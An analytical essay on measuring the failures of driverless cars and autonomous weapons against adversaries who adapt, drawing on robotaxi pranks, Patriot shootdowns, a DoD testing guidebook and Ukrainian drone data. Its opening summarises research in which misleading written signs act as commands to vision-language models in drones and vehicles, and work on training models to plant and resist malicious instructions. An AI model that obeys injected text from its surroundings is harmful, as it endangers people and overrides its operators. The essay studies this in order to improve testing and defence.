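Some newer robots and drones use vision-language models, which process images and text together. Developers hope these models will use common sense in rare situations with little training data. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) show in *CHAI* that this ability also gives opponents a new way to attack. They placed misleading written instructions, for example on signs, where the machine's camera would see them, and the model could treat the words as a command. They tested the attack on a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing, a driving system, a system that tracks objects from the air and a real robotic vehicle. It consistently outperformed the best earlier attacks.

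The experiments suggest that average failure can fall while worst-case failure rises, although beating earlier attacks doesn't establish how often a commercial drone would obey a sign. A model that understands an improvised "bridge out" notice may fail less often in ordinary conditions but more often when somebody writes a notice to mislead it. Field data from places without opponents would show only the improvement.

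Training against attackers may help. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training one language model to plant malicious instructions and others to resist them. Resistance to attacks held out of training rose fairly steadily. The attackers tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, as the Go adversaries had, but setting them against several defenders at once produced more variety. Held-out attacks are a better test than familiar ones, and the Go results suggest a harder test, in which a new attacker trains against the finished model.

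### Cones on the bonnet

Robotaxis already have opponents. In the summer of 2023, campaigners in San Francisco protested against driverless cars by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo vehicles. The cars stopped and did not move until somebody took the cone off.

The attack needed no access to the software, no training and almost no money. Littlewood and colleagues separate two things that an ordinary failure rate combines, which are how many breaches a given amount of effort produces and how much effort people make over time. Nearly every attempt with a cone succeeded, so the number of stopped cars depended on how many people chose to try. That number can rise a hundredfold in a week without any change to the cars, and fall again when the campaigners lose interest, so a low rate of such stops is evidence that few people want to try.

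When someone immobilises a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on it, crash statistics leave the incident out unless somebody hits the stationary car. California's new count of immobilised cars would also miss it if a passer-by removed the cone and the car drove away. To measure interference, an operator would have to record each attempt, what the person did and whether it worked. Those records would separate how vulnerable the car is from how many people exploit the weakness.

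Stopping is also the right response to many strange objects, and to a person standing in the road. Anyone who knows that a robotaxi won't run them over can keep it from moving by standing in front of it. Making the car less cautious would frustrate pranksters but endanger everyone else, so part of the remedy has to come from remote staff, the police or the law. These pranks probably have little effect on Waymo's injury record, because a car that stops for a cone is rarely dangerous. On city streets with few determined opponents, the average injury rate is still a good estimate of the harm people will suffer.

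### What an attack costs

Many engineers object that worst cases are often impractical. An attacker who needs detailed knowledge of the software, perfect lighting and a specially printed panel to disguise a stop sign could more easily steal the sign or throw a brick from a bridge. A company that spent its safety budget on defending against such attacks might neglect school buses and roadworks, which its cars encounter every day.

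Security researchers can accept most of this and reply that evaluations should then measure cost. If each attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying will spend an average of *c*/*p* per success. Here are three ways of causing the same failure, with invented figures.

| Attack | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Average cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
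| Stage a road closure | $10 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Put up a false sign | $200 | 1 in 10 | $2,000 |
| Use specialist equipment | $50,000 | 9 in 10 | about $56,000 |

The false sign is the cheapest way to cause a failure, even though the specialist equipment has the highest failure rate. Suppose engineers cut the sign's chance of success to one in 1,000. Causing a failure that way now costs $200,000, up from $2,000, so a sensible opponent switches to staged closures at $10,000 per failure. The whole system has become only five times as expensive to attack. A company that reported the hundredfold improvement would be describing its repair accurately, but it would mislead people about its security.

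The attacker's reward also matters. Littlewood and colleagues point out that it need not equal the owner's loss, since people also attack for money, revenge or curiosity. The campaigners with cones wanted publicity, and a video of a single stopped car could provide it.

Estimates of the effort an attack takes cover only the attacks that somebody has thought of. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible attack even in principle, because attackers invent new ones. The easiest known attack therefore sets an upper limit on the effort an opponent needs, and the true minimum may be far lower. Before 2022, the easiest known way to beat KataGo reliably was to build a stronger Go program, but afterwards a person who had studied a few game records could do it.

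## The dispute over testing autonomous weapons before use or in combat

Researchers could train one adversary after another against a frozen copy of KataGo because losing a game of Go harms nobody. An army that wants to know how an autonomous weapon copes with a resourceful enemy can hire people to play the enemy on a test range, or it can use the weapon in combat and observe how it performs.

People who insist on independent trials before use argue that discovering a weapon's faults in combat harms soldiers and civilians. The United States has an office to oversee such trials, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In a letter to the secretary, Senator Warren's office (2026) says Congress created the testing office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests.

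Those who favor testing in combat answer that no test range contains a real enemy, and that the enemy will have changed tactics before a long trial ends. Delay can also lead to deaths among troops who go without a weapon that might have protected them.

### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

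The words "realistic and practicable" limit what the opponent is assumed to be able to do, much as security researchers limit an attacker when they calculate a worst-case failure rate. But the directive gives no method for estimating that limit. It also sets no maximum failure rate or other threshold for risk and reliability, though it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds.

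The directive defines failure broadly, to include failures caused by jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under this definition, a weapon that misses because the enemy jammed it has failed, whereas a robotaxi company can fairly point out that another driver caused a crash. A weapon that never fired would avoid all unintended engagements but be useless, and the directive notes that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

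Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This rule is sensible because it gives changes in the enemy the same weight as changes in the software, but it is hard to apply in a fast-moving war. If a review takes three months and the enemy changes its jamming every six weeks, for example, approvals will always be out of date if every change counts as substantial, and an old approval will cover untested jamming if none does.

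The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover testing, which the directive requires in a separate section.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks. Ukrainian target lock would probably count as semi-autonomous, since the operator marks the target, but it would still need testing against adaptive adversaries. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

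A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg report carried in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* described the revision as still under way in July. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or what changes it made.

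The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a passage saying that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told reporters that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one hit a British Tornado, killing both crew, and on 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between those dates, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so such weapons were difficult to test even without machine learning.

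A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules for recognising these missiles were broad, covering types found around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery was also relaying its communications through another unit because its own equipment had not arrived, and the crew had little time to decide whether to fire.

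None of these problems is unusual, but a trial would rarely have combined them. If a dead transponder, poor communications, and a friendly aircraft on a missile-like path each had an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring in a run, all three would occur together once in 1,000 runs on average.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the batteries millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 95% chance of recording no shootdowns.

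The mix of targets also differed from what the Army had prepared for. It had trained crews to trust a largely automatic system suited to heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, and nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

So far, the case shows trials missing field conditions. But the board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The exercises had revealed this weakness, and the military had not acted on it. This strengthens the case for testers who are independent enough to protest when problems go unfixed. It also weakens the argument that more testing would have been enough.

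A record of hits in combat would not have revealed the fault either. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board judged it a substantial success in that role. An army that bought more of whichever weapons hit their targets would have bought more Patriots without fixing the fault.

### What the 2025 guidebook tells testers to do

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams on how to meet the directive's standard. According to the guidebook, weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions can easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Ten factors with ten settings each give 10 billion combinations, and testing them all at one a minute would take 19,000 years.

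The guidebook therefore recommends running as many combinations as possible in faster-than-real-time simulation, and using live trials to check the simulator and examine the worst regions. Boundary search helps find those regions by looking for places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour. Suppose a drone's simulated hit rate is 92% in light smoke, 88% in moderate smoke and 25% in slightly thicker smoke. Live trials should then concentrate on smoke densities between the last two. The method needs a simulator that represents smoke well, because a simulator that puts the boundary in the wrong place could send testers to the wrong conditions.

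In adversarial testing, people or AI programs play the enemy. They probe for weaknesses, the engineers respond, and the cycle repeats with different attacks. As with the Go programs, a weapon that survives these attacks may still lose to a better attacker. The guidebook also warns that the testers' assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats.

Careful analysis before a trial can also find many safety issues. The guidebook describes a team that examined an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before test flights. The team looked at how people and software passed control to each other, and at commands that could be dangerous if they came too early or too late. It found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that standard checks miss hazards,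 though it doesn't show how many hazards the team also missed.

Task-based certification is perhaps the guidebook's most useful idea for this dispute. Testers could certify a weapon for one task at a time, as trainee pilots qualify for one kind of flying at a time. They might certify a drone to attack warships in open water, where there are few bystanders, but not yet to attack vehicles in a town. Troops would get the weapon sooner, and the riskiest uses would wait for more evidence. The certificate would also have to state which countermeasures it covers, since a drone that finds ships in clear conditions may not find them when decoys are present.

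The guidebook also suggests plotting failures over time, as Zhao and colleagues did with Waymo's disengagements, to predict when a weapon will be good enough. It notes that most of these growth models do not account for changes in the environment. A weapon's environment includes the enemy. If failures fall from 30 to 10 per 100 engagements over a year of trials against one jammer, the curve may predict 5 by the next spring, but failures could jump to 40 if the enemy introduces a new jammer.

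The guidebook concedes a good deal to those who favour combat evidence, accepting that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the gravest failures are very rare. Testing should therefore continue after fielding, with continuous monitoring and with red teams, groups that deliberately try to make the weapon fail. Few informed supporters of trials can now claim that trials are sufficient, but they can claim that a weapon should pass them before anyone relies on it.

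### Letting results decide

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, an effort to set up a new military command for autonomous and robotic weapons, on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target date of 1 October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth argued that the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, not the superiority of any one drone. Purchasing decisions and money would move closer to front-line units, which would work directly with companies.

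In a letter of 19 October quoted by MeriTalk, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote, "Evidence will decide outcomes." They said competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military expanded and which it cut. They also promised that nobody would declare the new systems "ready on paper".

This is less extreme than a policy of testing only in combat, since competitions and exercises are trials of a kind. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes another line from the leaders, "Urgency does not excuse imprecision." The letter leaves open who runs the exercises and whether that person can stop a purchase. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate bill that would give a similar robotics command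 its own budget and its own authority over operational tests, so the organisation that chose a weapon would also oversee its testing.

Ukraine has the most developed system for collecting feedback on weapons from combat. Drone units film their strikes and upload the video to the military's digital battle-management system, where staff check it. Under a programme that began in 2024, units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on drones and other equipment in an online market run by Brave1, the government's defence-technology organisation. Units choose what to order, so drones that often miss should get fewer orders. Since July 2025, Brave1 has also invited foreign companies to send weapons for Ukrainian troops to try at the front and report on.

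The main advantage of testing in combat is the amount of data it produces. Suppose that units attack with 200 drones of one type every day and hit with half of them. If new jamming cuts the hit rate to 35%, the daily count falls from about 100 hits to about 70. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 14, so the developers would notice the drop within a day or two. A trial with 30 shots would expect 15 hits before the change and 10 or 11 after it, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Drones in combat also face the enemy's actual jammers, while the guidebook's testers can only guess which jammers the enemy will use next month.

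This seems to me a strong argument about hits against an adapting enemy, and it is hard to see how any test range could do as well.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon was shrinking its test office while planning to field weapons faster. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law did not require or that duplicated others' work, and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. A staffing table from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, shows a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records that the land warfare group had 19 posts before the order and 5 in January.

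The office also cut the number of weapon programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. Staff fell proportionally more, so the average number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six, then fell to about four after the partial recovery. These averages include administrative staff but exclude military officers. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

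Staff told GAO's auditors that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare among the gaps, which is worrying because jamming has shaped the drone war in Ukraine more than any other countermeasure. The office also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months.

In the summary of its findings, GAO says the reorganisation streamlined some processes. It warns of a risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but does not identify a weapon that already has. The lack of an example is weak reassurance, because an office with too few experts would be less likely to document one.

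Fast-track programmes get the least scrutiny. Senator Warren's office cites GAO's figure that only 15 of roughly 110 were on the oversight list in February 2026. Some of the office's staff feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid realistic testing. If autonomous weapons are bought through the fast track, the directive's standard will still apply, but often nobody outside the service buying the weapon will check whether the weapon meets it.

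By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports from its public website. A defence official explained that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable in principle, but it is a weak reason to withdraw reports that had been public for years, because any serious adversary will already have copied them. The removal most affects outside experts, who could have used the reports to compare test results with the weapons' later performance.

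### What a trial cannot count

Even a well-staffed office can afford few live shots. With 60 shots and six countermeasures to try, testers could fire ten against each. If all ten shots against one jammer hit, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate against it would still be 26%.

Unintended engagements are harder still to test for. If a weapon attacks the wrong object once in every 500 engagements, 60 live shots would have an 89% chance of showing no such error, yet a war with 10,000 attacks would contain about 20. Simulation and adversarial testing can expose more of these errors by deliberately creating dangerous situations, such as a civilian lorry driving past the target just as the drone loses its link, but testers have to think of those situations first.

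### What combat leaves unrecorded

Combat would supply the missing numbers only if someone recorded failures as reliably as successes. A hit produces dramatic video and, in Ukraine, earns points, while a drone that loses its link and comes down in a field does neither.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of hits that get recorded and *b* the share of misses. Then

recorded odds of a hit = true odds × *a*/*b*.

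Suppose units launch 1,000 drones and 400 hit. If 90% of hits get recorded but only 30% of misses, the file contains 360 hits and 180 misses, and the weapon appears to hit 67% of the time instead of 40%. More combat would not correct this, because the records of the next 100,000 launches would have the same bias.

Stock records partly solve this problem. If the unit knows it used 1,000 drones, it can tell that 460 have no recorded outcome. The true hit rate must then lie between 36%, if all of those missed, and 82%, if all of them hit. That range is too wide to help anyone choose between two drones. Sending a second drone to film a random sample of attacks would narrow it, though this would require extra drones.

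Target lock makes the problem worse. If the operator loses the video when jamming cuts the link, they cannot see whether the drone hit the tank, hit nothing, or switched to a passing car. A unit is therefore least likely to have footage of the cases that matter most for judging the autonomy.

Units earn no points for reporting that a drone struck civilians or friendly troops, and they may have good reason not to report it. The dead may also be in territory that the attackers cannot reach. A low count of unintended engagements could therefore mean that the weapon discriminates well or that nobody could check.

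The points also influence what units do. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said in 2025 that the number of enemy soldiers killed doubled within a month after the reward for each rose from two points to six. Drones can't have become twice as accurate in that time. Units presumably hunted soldiers more often, and may have filmed more of their strikes. The government may have wanted this, but it makes a change in the totals weak evidence of whether the weapons improved.

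Manufacturers further filter the results they quote from the front. They can choose the unit, the month and the definition of a hit, and secrecy prevents rivals from checking. A commander also tends to send a weapon where it is likely to work, so its record may be a poor guide to how it would perform elsewhere. Ukrainian hit and interception figures should be read with both kinds of selection in mind.

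Distinguishing missed targets from attacks on the wrong people narrows much of the disagreement. When a cheap drone misses, its side loses a drone but learns from the failure, and combat reveals such failures faster than any trial. When a weapon attacks the wrong people, the loss is permanent and may never be recorded. The case for independent trials before use is much stronger for this kind of failure, even though the trials will miss rare errors. An army could field a weapon quickly for tasks with few bystanders, keep collecting results, and require new evidence before allowing it near a town. The 2025 guidebook's task-based certification would permit this, provided that an independent body issues the certificates.

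### Practice outside the United States

Ukraine itself screens some drones before they reach combat. Its defence ministry must approve a new drone before the armed forces can adopt it as standard equipment, although the ministry has shortened the procedure during the war and units also get drones from volunteers. The approval mainly keeps out equipment that doesn't work at all, and units find out in combat which of the rest works well.

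Britain puts more weight on argument and evidence produced before a weapon is used. Its military suppliers have long had to produce safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on AI call for testing throughout a system's life. The rules leave each project to decide how much evidence is enough for its level of risk, so Britain has no general pass mark either.

Most countries have also accepted a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own rules. A lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon needs to know how often it attacks the wrong thing, because the law forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. Article 36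 sets no maximum failure rate and prescribes no tests, and states rarely publish their reviews.

Governments have debated a treaty on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. In the 2026 talks, American officials opposed standards that might hold back innovation and argued that AI could make force "more precise and accurate". That may be true, but showing it would require counting unintended engagements with and without the AI, under comparable conditions and against an enemy trying to cause them.

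## Whether road measures and hit rates survive an enemy who adapts

Each measure used for driverless cars has a counterpart for weapons, but an enemy can distort most of the weapon measures in ways that ordinary traffic does not distort the car measures.

| On the road | For a weapon | What carries over | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Engagements attempted | A count of failures still needs a measure of exposure | Commanders choose when to attack, and the enemy chooses many of the conditions |
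| Crashes | Misses and unintended engagements | Both count the outcome people care about | The two need separate counts, and unintended engagements may never come to light |
| Disengagements | Attacks that the operator aborts | Each one marks a moment worth examining | An operator who has lost the radio link cannot abort |
| Human benchmark | The same attack with a manually guided weapon | Both compare the machine with what it replaces | The enemy can change the benchmark as well as the weapon |

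The number of engagements is a sensible denominator for a miss rate but an awkward one for the rate of attacks on the wrong target. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, reports that Patriot made 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war and that two of them hit friendly aircraft. That is 18%, which Army investigators called unacceptable, but the report puts the rate per friendly sortie at only about one in 20,000.

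Both figures are correct. The 18% measures how often a decision to fire was wrong, and the rate per sortie measures the risk to a pilot flying past. Neither is easy to apply to another war. If Iraq had fired 100 missiles at the defended areas instead of nine, the same two errors would have made up only 2% of engagements. The 18% also comes from a tiny sample, and its 95% interval runs from 2% to 52%.

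Counts of operator aborts have the same faults as disengagement counts, and jamming can also lower them. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that after a drone locks on to its target, the pilot can make small corrections only while the link lasts. If jamming cuts the link, nobody can call off the attack. A fall in aborts could therefore mean that the guidance has improved or that more pilots have lost contact with their drones.

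Operators also call off attacks before launch, and a hit rate that counts only launched drones leaves these out. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles. The drones hit their targets in 43% of sorties. The success rate drops to between 20% and 30% when it includes requests that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. The team must therefore have declined between 30% and 53% of requests.

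An enemy who adapts can also change the benchmark. Suppose a manually flown drone hits 40% of the time and a self-guiding one 60%. If the enemy doubles its jamming and the manual rate falls to 20% while the self-guiding rate stays at 60%, the self-guiding drone goes from 1.5 times the manual hit rate to three times, without having improved.

Comparing averages also hides how errors cluster. Scharre points out that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake, whereas thousands of identical weapons might. Suppose an operation involves 1,000 attacks, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting the wrong target. Pilots who err independently would make about one such mistake per operation, while identical software might make none in 999 operations and 1,000 in the next. The average is the same, but an army could probably survive the pilots' errors more easily.

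### Arguing from robotaxis to weapons

Mary Cummings, a researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, thinks armies can learn a good deal from self-driving cars, partly because armies rarely share data on their own failures. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she divides California's 2023 robotaxi crashes into four groups. Half followed possible false detections, in which the car braked for something that wasn't there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people, 10% followed missed detections and 7% followed planning mistakes.

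According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused 17% of the crashes. The other causes became apparent only once the cars were on real streets. Cummings concludes that armies that test AI weapons only in simulation may never discover how those weapons fail. Cummings calls for physical test ranges, shared test protocols and human certification of each system, but does not want a ban, because the same software also runs household devices and aircraft.

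The figure for false detections is weaker evidence than it looks, because a car that avoids most other kinds of crash will have a high share of rear-end crashes even if it has few of them. Cummings finds it worrying that other vehicles rear-ended the robotaxi in 50% of its crashes, when the share for human drivers is about 30%. But suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them from behind. A fleet with 36 crashes over the same distance, 18 of them from behind, has a 50% share but 40% fewer rear-end crashes. In Waymo's actual record, other vehicles rear-end its cars less often than they rear-end human drivers.

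The broader argument still holds despite this objection. Waymo tested heavily and achieved a low injury rate but still discovered new kinds of failure in service, involving school buses, floods and roadworks, and a weapon developer has no obvious reason to expect better.

Cummings also rejects the claim that AI drives better than people, on the grounds that remote staff help every robotaxi. For judging a taxi service this hardly matters, since the crash rate covers the staff as well as the software. It matters a great deal for weapons. Part of a robotaxi's good record may be due to people it can call on when it is confused, and a jammed drone has nobody to call. (Cummings' further warning that generative AI cannot reason about space relies on studies from around 2023 and 2024, which are too old to settle what current models can do.)

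In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre says driving is a good problem for AI because developers can collect plenty of data, test the car where it will operate and judge it by a clear standard, which is avoiding accidents. But even if a weapon does very well in tests, Scharre says, "we don't know what the enemy is going to do".

There may also be no clear standard for judging whether an engagement was a mistake. Scharre gives the example of a drone looking at someone in a dark alley. Researchers could measure how often its software tells a rifle from a rake. But whether a person with a rifle is an enemy fighter depends on context, because civilians in some places carry rifles for protection, and two competent observers may disagree. An evaluator must settle such cases before counting unintended engagements.

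These arguments are compatible. Tests on a physical range can show, before any enemy is involved, that a weapon detects targets that are not there, but they cannot show what next year's countermeasure will be. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI depends on a supportive institutional setting, so armies are more likely to use it where their work is already highly institutionalised. Good records from those parts of the armed forces would be weak evidence of how AI would perform at the front.

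### How much AI guidance helped in Ukraine

The most widely quoted figure for learned control in combat comes from Bondar's study. Self-guidance over the final approach raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, which Bondar describes as a three- to four-fold improvement. (The ranges themselves allow anything from 3.5 to eight times.)

Bondar held dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She reports that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but some of those companies sell the guidance. The study gives no number of attacks, no dates and no breakdown by target. Self-guiding drones were scarce. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports that only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine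 ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance, although Bondar cautioned that the real total might be much higher. If the army gave scarce drones to its better units, some of the improvement is due to the pilots.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison group. Operators told Bondar that cheap FPV missions typically succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time. A rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the skilled pilots.

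Jajcay's record allows a rough check. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties. If guidance had kept all those drones flying and each had hit its target, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. So 70–80% is possible only if guidance defeats nearly all the jamming or also corrects many of the pilots' own errors. In about another 10% of sorties, the drones reached the target but failed to explode. Counting those as hits would have given a rate of 53% instead of 43%.

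The evidence supports a benefit under jamming, probably a large one, but it doesn't establish that a three- to four-fold gain is inherent to the technology.

The 2026 data are more systematic but still don't include a combat hit rate. In September, Brave1 and the defence ministry ran their first large trial of guidance modules against moving ground targets. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on from more than 500 metres away and hit the target with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it scored two hits in at most three attempts, and six of the seven companies passed.

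For a module with a true hit rate of *p*, the chance of passing is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A module that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 30% of the time would pass 22% of the time. The trial can reasonably screen out equipment that doesn't work, but it cannot distinguish a good module from a mediocre one. The published rules don't mention decoys or other countermeasures.

Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports the other headline figure from the same announcement, a tenfold rise in strikes. Without the number of attacks, we can't tell from this rise whether accuracy improved, because ten times as many drones with an unchanged hit rate would produce it. Ukraine did greatly expand its use of these drones, and the drones themselves changed too. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*,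 dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Russian defenses also changed. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* reports that Ukraine was striking Russian electronic-warfare and radar sites in the spring of 2026, which would help all its drones, including those that didn't guide themselves.

### Interception of long-range drones

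Ukraine also defends its own cities against Russian attacks, and Russia adapts. The figures for 2025 come from the Ukraine Air War Monitor, as summarised in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*. The figures for 2026 come from the Ukrainian government via the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) and cover missiles as well as drones, so the two sets do not form one continuous series.

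| Month | What the figure covers | Intercepted | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Long-range drones | 98% | 2% |
| October 2025 | Long-range drones | 80% | 20% |
| November 2025 | Long-range drones | 84% | 16% |
| December 2025 | Long-range drones | 81% | 19% |
| December 2025 | All aerial targets | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| February 2026 | All aerial targets | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| March 2026 | All aerial targets | 89.9% | 10.1% |

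A drop from 98% to 80% sounds modest, but the share of drones getting through rose tenfold. In December 2025, 987 of 5,131 did.

The obvious explanation is that Russia launched more drones than the defences could handle. An analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn* made this argument in 2025, after an attack with 728 drones and decoys. A defence that can stop 400 drones a night would stop all of a 400-drone attack but only 80% of a 500-drone attack, even if every gun and interceptor performed as well as before.

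Saturation alone probably does not explain the fall in interception rates. The Monitor reports that the number of Russian long-range drones declined steadily from August 2025, yet the interception rate was lowest in October. In December there were 6% fewer drones than in November, but the interception rate was also lower. Russia could still have concentrated its launches into fewer, heavier nights, which monthly totals would not show.

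The opposite happened in March 2026, when launches rose by about 28% from February but the share getting through fell so much that the number that did dropped by roughly 10%. By then Ukraine had many more interceptor drones. One investor told CEPA they were destroying about a third of Russian aerial targets. Russia, meanwhile, had gone from attacking mostly at night to attacking around the clock, and was moving towards faster, jet-powered drones.

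These figures are useful for judging how well Ukraine's air defence protects people, but they do not measure learned control separately because they combine the results of missiles, aircraft, gun crews, jamming and interceptor drones. Pilots still flew most of those drones by hand, according to an engineer quoted by CEPA.

Russian defences have adapted to Ukrainian drones in the same way. The Ukrainian company Fire Point introduced its FP-1 long-range attack drone in late 2024. In June 2026 its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, told a trade show that the drone's success rate had fallen from an initial level of around 70% to 10% (Trimble, 2026, *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*). Terekh gave no sample and did not define success, but the figure is more believable than most company figures because manufacturers have little reason to exaggerate a decline in their own product. Terekh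 also mentioned early signs of recovery, without details.

### Guided shells under jamming

Hit rates fell in this way before learned control was common. Excalibur is a GPS-guided American artillery shell. Ukrainian researchers studied nearly 3,000 of these shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. Kyiv Post reports that the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August.

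The decline was almost certainly real, but its size is uncertain. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, crews fired far fewer shells late in the study, and nobody observed where many of them landed. If, say, half of August's shells went unobserved and 6% of the others hit, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 3% to 53%. The military's response is better evidence of a decline. Two artillery commanders told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Japan Times (2024), that the Ukrainian military stopped using the affected weapons.

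Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes a statement to Congress by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute that Excalibur fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks and that new weapons generally peak for only about two weeks. This decline is more than six times as fast as the one in the Ukrainian study. Patt may have had a particular sector in mind, but the quoted passage gives no sample, so the Ukrainian study's seven-month decline is better supported.

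The two-week peak did not hold for every weapon. Guided bombs called JDAMs arrived in February 2023 and began missing within weeks. The manufacturer supplied more resistant guidance in May, but Russia increased its countermeasures, and the hit rate reached a new low in July. The rate was still above 60% for much of the year. Nearly 90% of GBU-39s, another air-dropped bomb, hit their targets, although Ukraine had used them for less than six months when the assessments ended. One Ukrainian official expected weapons that worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year.

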